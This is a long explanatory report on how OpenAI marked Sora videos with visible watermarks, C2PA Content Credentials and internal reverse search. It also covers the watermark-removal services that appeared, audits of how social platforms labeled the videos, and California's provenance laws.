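# How OpenAI marked Sora videos: watermarks, C2PA metadata and removal tools

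## Sora and OpenAI's plan for marking its videos

Sora was a video generator from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A user typed a description or supplied an image, and Sora returned a short clip that could pass for camera footage. OpenAI offered three ways to tell Sora clips from camera footage: a visible watermark on the picture, a signed record inside the video file, and search tools that its own staff could use to trace a clip back to Sora. OpenAI has since closed Sora, but the clips that users downloaded remain in circulation, with any marks they still have.

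### From launch to shutdown

OpenAI previewed the first Sora model in February 2024 and released a faster version to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024. Clips could be up to 20 seconds long at up to 1080p, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Sora is here* (2024). Users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had no access at first.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The model generated speech and sound effects along with video. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the social iPhone app that came with it, also named Sora. Users could scroll a feed of generated clips, remix one another's work, and put themselves or consenting friends into a scene after a short recording of face and voice. The app launched by invitation in the United States and Canada. The trade publication TechInformed reports that on 6 October OpenAI added an API, which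 let other companies' software request Sora 2 videos directly.

The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, but by January 2026 downloads had dropped 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. OpenAI withdrew Sora 1 from US users on 13 March 2026 and announced on 24 March that it would discontinue the rest of Sora. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* quotes a spokesperson who cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would keep working on simulations of the physical world, for use in robotics.

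The Sora website and app closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI told users in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it would permanently delete their Sora data after any final export window. It gave developers six months' notice of the API shutdown in its *Deprecations* list and offered no replacement. The models and the Videos API shut down on schedule on 24 September 2026, as a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2* page for developers confirms.

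Sora may return under another company. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks between OpenAI and a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. The start-up's founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The companies had not decided whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to generate video. If the start-up ran the model itself, it would presumably also decide how to mark the videos.

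### Why OpenAI did not rely on filters

OpenAI screened prompts, uploads and finished frames, and blocked those that broke its rules. The *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety document for Sora 1, reports that the filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of violating examples in a test of roughly 500 synthetic prompts, and that 88.80% of the items it flagged were true violations. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in the political persuasion category, the second model's safeguards blocked 95.52% of unsafe outputs and let through 98.67% of harmless ones.

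Those figures are respectable, but they measure only whether the system stops content that already violates a policy when Sora makes it. Much deceptive content does not violate a policy at that point. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which a filmmaker may want for good reasons but which becomes disinformation once someone presents it as a real current event. The false claim is in a caption added later, on a platform that OpenAI does not run. A filter strict enough to stop the clip would also stop the filmmaker. OpenAI judged it "not practical nor advisable to prevent every form of contextually problematic content", and gave this dependence on context as its reason for working on provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from and how someone made or changed it. It repeated the point for Sora 2, acknowledging that classifiers do not easily detect some deceptive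 content.

The argument seems sound, within limits. A viewer who knows that software made the protest clip has no reason to believe it shows today's news, whatever the caption. But OpenAI controlled the moment of generation, and much of the protection depends on what happens afterwards. A mark protects viewers only if it stays with the clip and reaches them, and people who mean to deceive have the most reason to remove it.

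### Watermarks, signed metadata and reverse search

A *visible watermark* is a logo or text drawn into the picture. Sora's was a small logo that moved around the frame. Viewers can read this kind of mark without special software, and it survives copying because it is part of the image.

An *invisible watermark* is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, its main strength is that it can survive screenshots and re-recording, which do not preserve a file's metadata.

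*Metadata* is information stored in a media file alongside the picture and sound, such as the date and the software used. Anyone can type false metadata into a file, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains an open standard for signing it. The generator writes a record of what made the file, known publicly as Content Credentials, and attaches a cryptographic signature. Software can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. Content Credentials can hold far more detail than a watermark, but they are easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several things that can strip or break them, such as uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots.

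*Reverse search* works without a mark. The company that made a clip checks whether a suspect video matches any of its stored outputs, or compact descriptions of them (often called fingerprints). Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a video file because the file doesn't contain it, but only someone with access to the company's store can run the search.

A February 2026 Microsoft report compared signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video. OpenAI said it used signed metadata and reverse search for Sora, and it also added the visible logo. Neither system card lists an invisible watermark. OpenAI's launch material mentions "invisible provenance signals", but this could mean the C2PA metadata, which viewers also cannot see.

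### One clip on its way to a viewer

Suppose that in early October 2025 a user of the Sora app asks for a video of a crowd shouting and waving flags outside a courthouse at night. The request breaks no rule, and the user downloads the clip and posts it on a video platform as a test for a short film. A second person plays it on a phone, records the screen, and posts the recording elsewhere with a caption claiming that it shows a riot in a real city that night. Suppose also that all three measures work as OpenAI described them.

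Someone watching the first post sees the moving logo and, if they recognize it, knows that Sora made the scene. They can't see the signed record while they watch. To use it, they would need either a label shown by the platform or the original file and a program that reads Content Credentials. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as the formats its public checker supports, but not video.

The platform is better placed to check because it receives the file itself. If its software looks for Content Credentials at upload, it can detect OpenAI's signature and label the post automatically. If the platform compresses the video into its own format without checking first, the record may be permanently lost.

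The second post is a screen recording, a new file without the signed record, so the second platform finds no credentials from OpenAI. The logo is still there unless the second person cropped, covered or erased it. If they did, neither viewers nor the platform have a mark left to identify the video. An invisible watermark might have helped the platform if it had access to a detector.

OpenAI could still search for the original with its tools that compare picture and sound. A re-recorded copy might match a stored video, and a match would show where the clip came from. But someone would first have to show OpenAI the clip. The Sora 1 card describes the search as a tool for the company's Intelligence & Investigation team, and mentions outside access only as possible partnerships to test it. A journalist with an hour to check the video had no published way to run the search.

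All three measures are also limited in what they can prove. On its help page about provenance signals, OpenAI warns that a signal does not guarantee that content is accurate or shown in the right context. It also warns that a missing signal does not rule out an OpenAI tool, since the file may come from a product that adds none or may have lost its signals after it was made. The courthouse clip could therefore be a Sora video even if it has no logo.

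### How OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI stated its commitments in the two system cards and in two public posts. The posts, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) and *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), share much of their text. The first came out the same day as Sora 2, and the second came out the day before the shutdown announcement. The wording differs in ways that matter when judging an unmarked clip.

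| Document | Visible watermark | C2PA metadata | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 1 system card, 9 December 2024 | "by default" | "on all assets" | helps staff assess origin "with high confidence" |
| Sora 2 system card, 30 September 2025 | on videos "downloaded from sora.com or the Sora app" | "on all assets", within first-party products | tools "to help assess" origin |
| *Launching Sora responsibly*, 30 September 2025 | "all outputs", "at launch" | "All Sora videos" | traces videos "with high accuracy" |
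| *Creating with Sora safely*, 23 March 2026 | "Many outputs" | "All Sora videos" | traces videos "with high accuracy" |

The visible watermark changed most. OpenAI added it to Sora 1 videos by default but let paying users download clips without it. The policy was strictest at the launch of Sora 2, when OpenAI said that "At launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark." The words "at launch" limited that promise, and the practice seems to have been short-lived. Around 11 October 2025, according to Roboin Blog (2025), subscribers to the expensive ChatGPT Pro plan noticed that videos they had made from text no longer carried the logo. By March 2026 OpenAI was writing that "many outputs" had moving watermarks, now with the creator's name. The only videos it still promised would always have watermarks when shared were those made from photos of real people.

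The March post also seems to contradict itself. It retains the earlier sentence that every Sora video "includes both visible and invisible provenance signals", but a few lines later it says only that "many" have a visible watermark. Both could be true if OpenAI counted something else as a visible signal, perhaps a label inside the app, but it named no such signal. More probably, someone updated one sentence but not the other.

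OpenAI consistently claimed that all Sora videos carried metadata, though a LessWrong user who tested downloaded files disputed this in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. OpenAI's claims about its search tools varied in strength, even on the same day. On 30 September 2025 it told the public that the tools could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", but it said in the Sora 2 card only that they would "help assess" whether its products had made a clip. None of the four documents gives an error rate.

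In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI introduces its list of measures as tooling "for our First-party (1P) products", meaning the ones it runs itself, such as the Sora app and sora.com. The card also says that Sora 2 will later be available through the API, but does not commit to marking those videos. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, explains how to create, extend, edit and download a clip, but mentions neither a watermark nor C2PA. This omission does not show that API files lacked marks. But someone who saw a Sora 2 clip in another company's app could rely only on the looser phrase "all Sora videos", and OpenAI never said whether that included such clips.

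## The visible watermark and the services that remove it

Within a week of the Sora 2 launch, several websites were offering to remove the logo, the only one of OpenAI's marks that viewers could see.

### A logo that moves around the frame

Sora 1's watermark was animated but stayed in one corner. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase*, a fact check of a clip from June 2025, describes a white waveform at the bottom right that turns into OpenAI's logo.

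OpenAI marked Sora 2 videos with a moving watermark, a small white cloud with cartoon eyes and the word "Sora". *Real vs AI*, a CNET guide to spotting deepfakes, describes the cloud as bouncing around the edges of the picture and compares it to TikTok's watermark. By March 2026 the mark also included the creator's name.

Because the watermark moves, cropping it out removes more of the picture than cropping out a fixed one. If a fixed logo occupied the bottom tenth of the frame, trimming that strip would leave 90% of the picture, and few viewers would notice the loss. If the logo visited all four edges and reached a tenth of the way in from each, a crop that avoided it for the whole clip would have to trim every side, leaving 80% of the width and 80% of the height, or 64% of the picture. The user who tested downloaded files for *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* also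 judged that cropping out the mark would remove a large part of the video.

Some people may accept that drawback. In a later fact check by Full Fact, an expert suspected that someone had made a 15-second clip of a person in uniform with Sora 2 and then cropped it to remove the marks. The expert based this suspicion on the clip's length and visual errors.

Moving the watermark protects much less against retouching. A logo drawn over a picture changes only the pixels it covers, and editing software can fill that small area with a plausible guess at what was behind it. The guess only has to convince someone watching on a phone. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on YouTube and TikTok, told Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) that some removal tools gave nearly perfect results, "especially if the video is very simple."

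A larger logo, or one across the middle of the picture, would have been harder to hide, but it would have spoiled the video for everyone. The mark OpenAI chose still drew complaints about its size. A reporter who tried the app for The Verge's *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* wrote that the watermark "isn't very large", while a customer on OpenAI's forum called it huge.

A visible watermark also doesn't label a video's audio. The Verge's reporter found that users could still take screenshots and record audio, although the app was supposed to prevent screen recording. Someone could therefore save a cloned voice from a Sora video and play it without the picture or its watermark.

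### Who could download videos without the logo

OpenAI let some customers download Sora videos without a visible watermark. Before releasing Sora 1, it collected feedback over nine months from more than 300 early users in over 60 countries. OpenAI says it decided to offer the option to paying users after artists in this group explained how a visible watermark limited their work. The files would still contain C2PA metadata. In practice, the option came only with ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024). Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, still got the watermark.

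OpenAI's statements about Sora 2 are harder to reconcile. In *Launching Sora responsibly*, OpenAI promised that all outputs would carry a visible watermark at launch. But The Verge's *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes* quotes another OpenAI launch release that allowed some videos made by Pro subscribers on the web to go without the watermark, unless they showed real people. OpenAI spokesperson Leah Anise confirmed to The Verge on the Wednesday of launch week that Pro users on Sora.com might get videos without the watermark.

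OpenAI had most likely planned the exemption but not yet switched it on. In an OpenAI forum thread, *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a Pro subscriber threatened to cancel within ten days unless the company removed the logo, so at least some Pro customers were getting marked files. Users noticed a change around 11 October that fits this explanation. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) reports that the logo also disappeared from text-based videos that Pro subscribers had made earlier, and that OpenAI had not officially announced the change at the time.

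Despite the exemption, Roboin Blog found the logo on videos made from an uploaded image and on everything made on the Plus plan. The image rule is broader than the exception for real people in OpenAI's release, perhaps because any uploaded picture might show a real person. Videos that developers made through the API had no logo, according to Roboin Blog and several people on the forum.

OpenAI did not mention the exemption in later statements to journalists. In December 2025 the company told WBUR (2025) that Sora "includes visible, dynamic watermarks and C2PA provenance metadata on downloaded videos". That was true of most users' downloads, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that a video without the logo had not come from Sora.

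There is a reasonable case for selling unmarked files. A filmmaker can't easily use a shot with a cartoon cloud drifting across it, and customers in the forum thread called their marked videos unusable for professional work. Misuse by a Pro subscriber should also be easier to investigate than an anonymous upload, because the subscriber has a paid account.

But the exception for real people protects those whose faces appear in a video, and does little for viewers misled about an event. The courthouse crowd in the earlier example doesn't depict any particular person. If a Pro subscriber had made that video from a text prompt in late October 2025, OpenAI would have supplied it without a logo, and the subscriber wouldn't have needed a removal service.

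### Removal services in the first three weeks

On 7 October 2025, a week after the launch, the technology news site 404 Media published *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. Its reporter found about half a dozen websites that removed the Sora logo, all easy to reach by searching social media for the watermark. They tested three, and each removed the logo seamlessly within seconds. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Axios reported that tutorials had also spread across YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the launch.

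Ten days later, Rubinson and Chomnalez published *OpenAI's Sora* (2025), a broader test for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Two analysts took the 20 claims in NewsGuard's database that had spread most recently, leaving out those about named public officials because Sora's rules already blocked such figures. They typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two rewordings.

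Sora produced a video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the false claim. Others showed the supposed events, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and US immigration officers detaining a toddler. Sora made videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations.

This result looks much worse than OpenAI's own test results for political persuasion, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI counted how often its system stopped videos that broke a specific policy, while NewsGuard counted how often Sora made videos illustrating false claims. A filter may not block a fake report that an airline removed a passenger over a hat if it has no information that the story is false. NewsGuard's sample was also small. Still, the result supports OpenAI's view that filters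 would miss much deceptive content, which left viewers more dependent on the watermark.

The analysts then uploaded a Sora video to one free removal tool, which returned a copy without the logo in about four minutes. The area where the logo had been was slightly blurred, but Rubinson and Chomnalez judged that an unsuspecting viewer could still take such a video for real. Sora typically took up to five minutes to make a ten-second clip, so even this slower tool added little to the work of making a convincing fake.

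NewsGuard asked OpenAI about the misuse of Sora and how easily people could remove its watermark. Spokesperson Niko Felix replied that the company takes action when it detects misuse, and listed the moving watermark, the C2PA metadata, the internal search tools and extra safeguards for videos that use a person's likeness. Felix did not address the question about removal.

404 Media and NewsGuard tried four tools between them on a handful of clips, so their results can't show how often removal succeeds or how many people used the tools. This matters little for judging the logo as a defense against deliberate deception, because someone who wants to deceive needs only one working tool.

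Removing the watermark could still leave traces. Carrasco advised Axios readers to look for a "spongy block" where the logo had been, and as of 12 October had not seen an undetectable AI video go viral. But viewers would check for traces only if they already suspected the video. The Verge describes a TikTok clip, styled as security camera footage, in which a man catches a baby falling from an apartment window. A blur appears to cover the Sora logo. The clip had almost two million views, and thousands of commenters were arguing over whether it was real.

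### Videos that misled people with the logo intact

Many people who spread Sora videos as real footage left the watermark on. The clip that Full Fact examined in June 2025 still had Sora 1's logo in the corner. It showed explosions over a city at night, and its caption said that Iran had attacked a US airbase in Qatar. Iran really had fired missiles at a base there on 23 June, which probably made the clip easier to believe.

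The moving logo did not solve this problem. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that people cited as evidence that, in early October 2025, police had detained and pepper-sprayed protesters from Antifa, a loose label for militant anti-fascist activists. All three spread with the watermark. They drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users appeared to believe them.

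In November, Miller (2025) fact-checked a similar clip, of a smiling riot policeman pepper-spraying a woman, in *Video Of Smiling Riot Policeman Pepper Spraying Woman With Shaved Head*. Miller cited the clip's Sora watermarks and traced it to an account whose other posts showed improbable scenes of wild animals and were also labeled as Sora productions. The same month, CFJC Today's *How Sora’s AI videos made going viral easy* (2025) reported that many of the gripping videos on social media carried an AI app's watermark, and that Sora videos had fooled many people.

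View counts don't show how many people believed a video, and none of these reports measured how many viewers noticed or understood the logo. One weakness of the design is that the mark names a product without saying that AI made the video. It tells nothing to a viewer who has never heard of Sora, and one used to TikTok may think a moving logo shows where the clip was posted. In the forum thread *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, a user described asking people what the mark was. Some didn't know, and others thought it came from a video editor. This is only an anecdote from someone who wanted the mark gone, but it is consistent with what happened with the protest clips. In a later NewsGuard test, chatbots mostly recognized the watermark as a sign of AI, but Grok misread it and attributed one marked clip to "Sora News".

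A plain label such as "made with AI" would probably have helped some of these viewers, but it would have been just as easy to remove as the watermark.

### Why two critics still wanted watermarks

404 Media asked two security experts about its findings. One of them, Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, was not surprised. He said that other AI models had carried visible watermarks before Sora, and that people had released code or services to remove those within hours too.

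Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, worried more about what people would do with the unmarked videos. Tobac showed 404 Media several realistic examples without watermarks. In one, a child begged their parents for bail money, and in another, a woman told a local news crew that she was going home without voting because her polling place had closed. Tobac warned that such videos could cost people their savings, keep voters at home or set off a panic. Tobac considered a watermark "not enough to prevent persistent nefarious users" from tricking people.

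Both experts still said that easy removal was no reason to stop using watermarks. Tobac called them "the bare minimum" for a company trying to limit the harm its video tools cause. The cases above support this view, because the people spreading the clips had left the logo in place, and Full Fact and Miller could quickly point to it as evidence that the footage was fake. Without it, they would have had to rely more on visual errors, which become rarer as models improve. The logo seems to have been most useful when people shared clips without trying to hide the source.

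Farid saw Sora 2 as one of a series of increasingly convincing generators, alongside Google's Veo 3. Farid described OpenAI as decent at using watermarks, Content Credentials and limits on what users can generate, but thought this made little difference in the long run because someone else would eventually release a model without such safeguards. If that is right, viewers can still treat a Sora logo as useful evidence that a clip is AI-generated, but they can infer less from a missing logo as more generators without watermarks appear.

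Farid also wanted to know whether OpenAI would adapt its safeguards and ban users who got around them. Tobac argued that social media companies would need to detect and label AI video when users upload it, and employ large teams to limit the reach of scams. 404 Media noted that technology companies have historically been bad at moderation on that scale.

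## Content Credentials in Sora files and on social platforms

Tobac wanted platforms to label AI videos when users upload them. Platforms could in principle have done this for Sora videos without recognizing the logo, because OpenAI promised to put Content Credentials in every file. This required OpenAI to keep its promise and platforms to read the credentials before their own processing destroyed them, and tests found problems with both.

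### How a generator signs a video

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the coalition's technical specification, describes how software makes the signed record. The software first writes statements about the file, called assertions. In a Sora clip, one assertion would record that a generative AI tool created the video.

The generator then ties these statements to the file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA-256, one of the three functions that the standard allows. Even a slight change to the data produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. For an MP4 video, the hash covers the whole file except a few listed parts, such as the space that holds the record itself.

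Finally, the generator creates a claim that lists the statements and a hash of each, and signs it with a private key that only the signer should hold. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the signer. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites.

In symbols, let V be the covered parts of the video and H the hash function. One statement, A₁, contains h = H(V). The claim C contains H(A₁), H(A₂) and so on, and the signature is s = Sign(k, C), where k is the private key. Someone who later receives a video V′ can use checking software to run four tests:

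1. Does the public key confirm that s is a signature on C?
2. Do the hashes of the statements match those in C?
3. Does H(V′) equal h?
4. Does the certificate lead back to an authority on a trust list, and was it in force at the time of signing?

An edited video fails the third test. If the editor changes h to match the edited video, it fails the second test instead. If they also change C, it fails the first, because they can't make a new signature without k. They could sign with their own key, but the certificate would not identify OpenAI as the signer unless they had tricked a trusted authority into issuing a false one.

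### What the credentials prove

A file that passes all four tests has not changed since the named signer signed it, but the statements in its credentials could still be false. The credentials do not establish whether the provenance data is true (C2PA, 2025). This matters little for a Sora clip, since OpenAI knows whether its own software made the video. OpenAI says that its provenance signals contain no details about the user, the organization or the prompt, so the record does not show who requested the clip.

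Missing credentials don't show whether a video came from Sora, because the tests can detect changes to a record but not its removal. If someone deletes the record, the video still plays normally and the file looks like one that never had a record.

When a platform compresses an upload, the data changes even if viewers see no difference, so the original hash no longer matches. The platform can solve this by signing a new record that refers to the old one. C2PA also describes an optional backup: the signer stores a copy of the record online, and software finds it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. OpenAI did not list this backup among its measures for Sora.

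Missing credentials also do not show that a video is fake. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, a public interest research group, notes that C2PA is not designed to detect traces of AI in an image. It also warns that content without C2PA metadata can be rated less trustworthy, so someone who films a real protest on an older phone could lose credibility.

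### Did every Sora video have them?

Three published tests of Sora 2 files gave different results: one in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), one in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, and one by the user mentioned earlier who disputed OpenAI's claim about metadata.

| Test | Date | Plan and interface | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | Not stated | Present in the one clip tested |
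| User who disputed OpenAI's claim | After the Sora 2 launch, exact date unclear | Web interface on a Windows computer | Absent from videos with the logo, present in Pro downloads without it |
| The Decoder | January 2026 | Web interface, plan not stated | Present with the download button, absent from a copy saved another way |

The record in the Post's clip identified the video as AI-generated and named Sora and the issuer, OpenAI. The user checked a video with the visible watermark using C2PA's public website and command-line tool, and neither found any metadata. The user concluded that OpenAI added metadata only to files without the watermark. If so, most customers' videos had no credentials, since only Pro subscribers could download videos without the watermark.

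The Decoder's result might explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI may have added the credentials only when its download function prepared a file, in which case two people who saved the same clip in different ways could get different results. This would fit the company's statement to WBUR in December 2025, which mentioned metadata only "on downloaded videos."

But the user described their files as downloads too. The Post did not report whether its clip had the logo or which plan its reporter used. If the reporter downloaded a clip without the logo on the Pro plan, the two results are consistent. If the clip had the logo, they conflict, unless OpenAI changed its practice between the tests or the testers got their files by different routes. The user's example of a video with the logo was credited to another Sora account, so it may have come from the public feed. Someone would have had to download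 the same clip on each plan on the same day to settle the question, which is no longer possible, but people who kept their original downloads could still check those.

Even when the credentials were present, viewers needed the right tool to find them. The Decoder asked ChatGPT about a Sora video that had credentials, and ChatGPT confidently answered that it found none.

### Videos made through the API

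The evidence about the API is more consistent. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the developers' version of Sora added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials. A year later, OpenAI said on its help page about provenance signals that the signals cover API outputs except for models "planned for imminent deprecation", and listed sora-2 as one of the exceptions.

OpenAI does not say when this exception began, so the page can't show what API files contained throughout the product's life. But together with the Post's report, the page suggests that developers could get unmarked videos for most or all of the nearly 12 months the API was open. OpenAI's claim that "all Sora videos" carried metadata would then be true only if it meant videos from OpenAI's own app and website.

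This gap seems more serious than the uncertainty about downloads. If someone had made the courthouse clip through the API, they would have had nothing to remove, and even a platform that read credentials perfectly would have found none. Developers could have signed the files with their own certificates, but someone planning to deceive viewers had no reason to.

### One Sora clip on eight platforms

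The Washington Post uploaded its signed Sora clip to eight major social platforms, using the default settings for a new post. None kept the credentials on the video or gave users access to them.

Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. YouTube put the notice in the video's description, which viewers had to click to see.

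The test used one clip on one occasion, so it can't show how often each platform would fail. But all eight lost the record, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results also suggest that a platform can discard credentials and still use them in some way. YouTube may have read the record at upload, then lost it during processing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, which investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

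According to the Post, TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had announced labels only for images. Snapchat appeared to have no ties to the standard, but Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

### Two larger audits

Indicator ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labeled images most reliably but caught only 55%. TikTok labeled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, so it would have missed any Sora clips in the sample.

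The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator reports these results:

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | Roughly 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. All of these figures combine different companies' tools, and all but Instagram's also combine images with videos, so they don't measure the success rate for Sora alone.

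According to a summary of the audit by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, so their failures were with content from Google or Meta. LinkedIn, for example, recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which would give a success rate of about 67% if each company supplied a third of the sample.

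This is the most encouraging result in any of these tests for platforms' ability to identify Sora videos. It is also indirect evidence that the OpenAI videos in the sample had readable credentials, since LinkedIn seems to rely on C2PA data. But IPTC does not say how many of the OpenAI items were videos, and the audit came the same month OpenAI announced Sora's closure. For most of the app's life, published tests had found much weaker labeling.

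IPTC maintains a standard tag that identifies AI-generated media. Meta's AI tool wrote this tag in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside the signed C2PA record. IPTC's analysis suggests that Instagram checked only the ordinary metadata, which may be why it missed the tag in OpenAI and Google files. If Instagram treated video the same way, it would have missed a Sora clip even if the clip's credentials were intact.

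### Did the platforms just need more time?

Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told The Washington Post that "adoption will take time and this work is ongoing". C2PA chair Andrew Jenks said the industry had to keep developing its approach so that users could see how content was made. Parsons expected more platforms to display the information within months.

The March audit partly supports them. It also found that OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA specification. Pinterest could read OpenAI's simpler records but not Google's.

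Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. That probably understates the work of preserving records through video processing, but Quinn's criticism seems fair for labels alone. Three platforms labeled every OpenAI item in the March test, so the others could presumably have done so too. TikTok had promised to label AI video almost two years earlier.

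In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had become a C2PA Conforming Generator Product. To join the C2PA conformance program, a company has to show that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements. Certificates for conforming products trace back to C2PA's official trust list, which replaced an interim list that the coalition froze on 1 January 2026. OpenAI said that conformance would give platforms a trusted way to read, preserve and pass along its provenance data.

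This does not oblige any platform to do so, and it came too late for most Sora videos. The app had closed three weeks earlier, and OpenAI's help page lists the API model as an exception. Older Sora files may still pass a check. C2PA says content signed with a valid certificate from the interim list will remain valid under the older trust rules. But the specification requires a trusted time-stamp to prove when the content was signed. Without one, a record stops being valid once the certificate expires.

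### What California will require

Starting 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to read and display this data. A 2025 law, AB 853, created the duty, and AB 2713 revised it on 30 September 2026. According to *AB 2713* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the duty applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months.

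Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must:

- detect whether provenance data accompanies the content it distributes;
- show users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated or substantially altered by AI, and name the AI system if there is one;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or its signature, as far as this is technically feasible.

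An earlier version of AB 853 would have let platforms meet the inspection requirement by offering the whole video for download with its data attached. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers changed this option to a download of the data alone because copyright owners privately raised concerns about piracy.

If a user uploaded the Post's signed clip to a large platform in January 2027, the platform would have to tell viewers that the clip came from Sora. YouTube's notice from October 2025 would probably not meet this requirement, because it named no AI system and viewers had to click to find it. The effect of the ban on stripping credentials is less clear, because a platform could argue that its video processing makes keeping them technically infeasible, although C2PA's option of signing a new record weakens that argument.

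The platform duty also will not help when there is nothing to detect, as with Sora videos from the API that never had credentials and copies that lost them before upload. Since 2 August 2026, a separate California rule has required large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. The Sora API stayed open for seven weeks after that date, and OpenAI has not explained how its exception for sora-2 fitted with the rule.

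## Tracing a Sora video once its marks are gone

Once a Sora clip had lost its logo and Content Credentials, only OpenAI's reverse search could trace it. People outside OpenAI had to judge the clip from its contents.

### How software matches a copy to its original

The cryptographic hashes in Content Credentials cannot find altered copies, so reverse search needs a description that stays nearly the same as long as the picture does. This description is called a fingerprint or perceptual hash.

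Such a description can be small. In a public contest to find copied videos, described in *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2023), contestants had to reduce each video to lists of at most 512 numbers, with no more than one list per second of video on average. At that rate, a ten-second clip becomes at most 5,120 numbers.

The contest's server compared a suspect clip with a stored one using lists of numbers, each representing part of a video. For every pair of lists, one from each video, it multiplied the numbers in matching positions and added up the products. The highest total was the score. One closely matching moment is enough for a high score, so the method can find a copy that someone has shortened or placed inside a longer video. Large systems usually follow this with a slower step that works out which segments match.

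A file and an altered copy of it may have different fingerprints. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a sound recording and a copy played 1.25 times as fast. The operator of a large store of fingerprints also has to use approximate search, which is faster than checking every entry but can miss a match.

The operator then has to choose a threshold, the score above which two clips count as a match. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated videos. False matches also become more likely as the store grows. Suppose a clip has a one in 100 million chance of falsely matching any single stored video, and the store holds 10 million videos. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000,000, or about 9.5%.

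Some fingerprints are too crude for a limit that strict. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports a test on images in which two kinds of 64-bit fingerprint detected nothing at a false-match rate of one in 100 million per pair, because even identical fingerprints were not strong enough evidence of a match. Fingerprints produced by neural networks did much better, because the true original usually scored well above any unrelated image.

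### What OpenAI disclosed about its search

OpenAI has published very little about how its own search worked. In the Sora 1 system card, OpenAI said it planned to research "reverse embedding search", which uses lists of numbers like those in the contest. Because that research was still only planned, the first tool may have used a simpler method.

By the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI could also search by audio. It said its search tools built on earlier systems for Sora 1 and ChatGPT images. Audio search is useful because erasing a logo or cropping the picture doesn't change the soundtrack. It might also help trace a voice that someone has saved from a Sora video without the picture.

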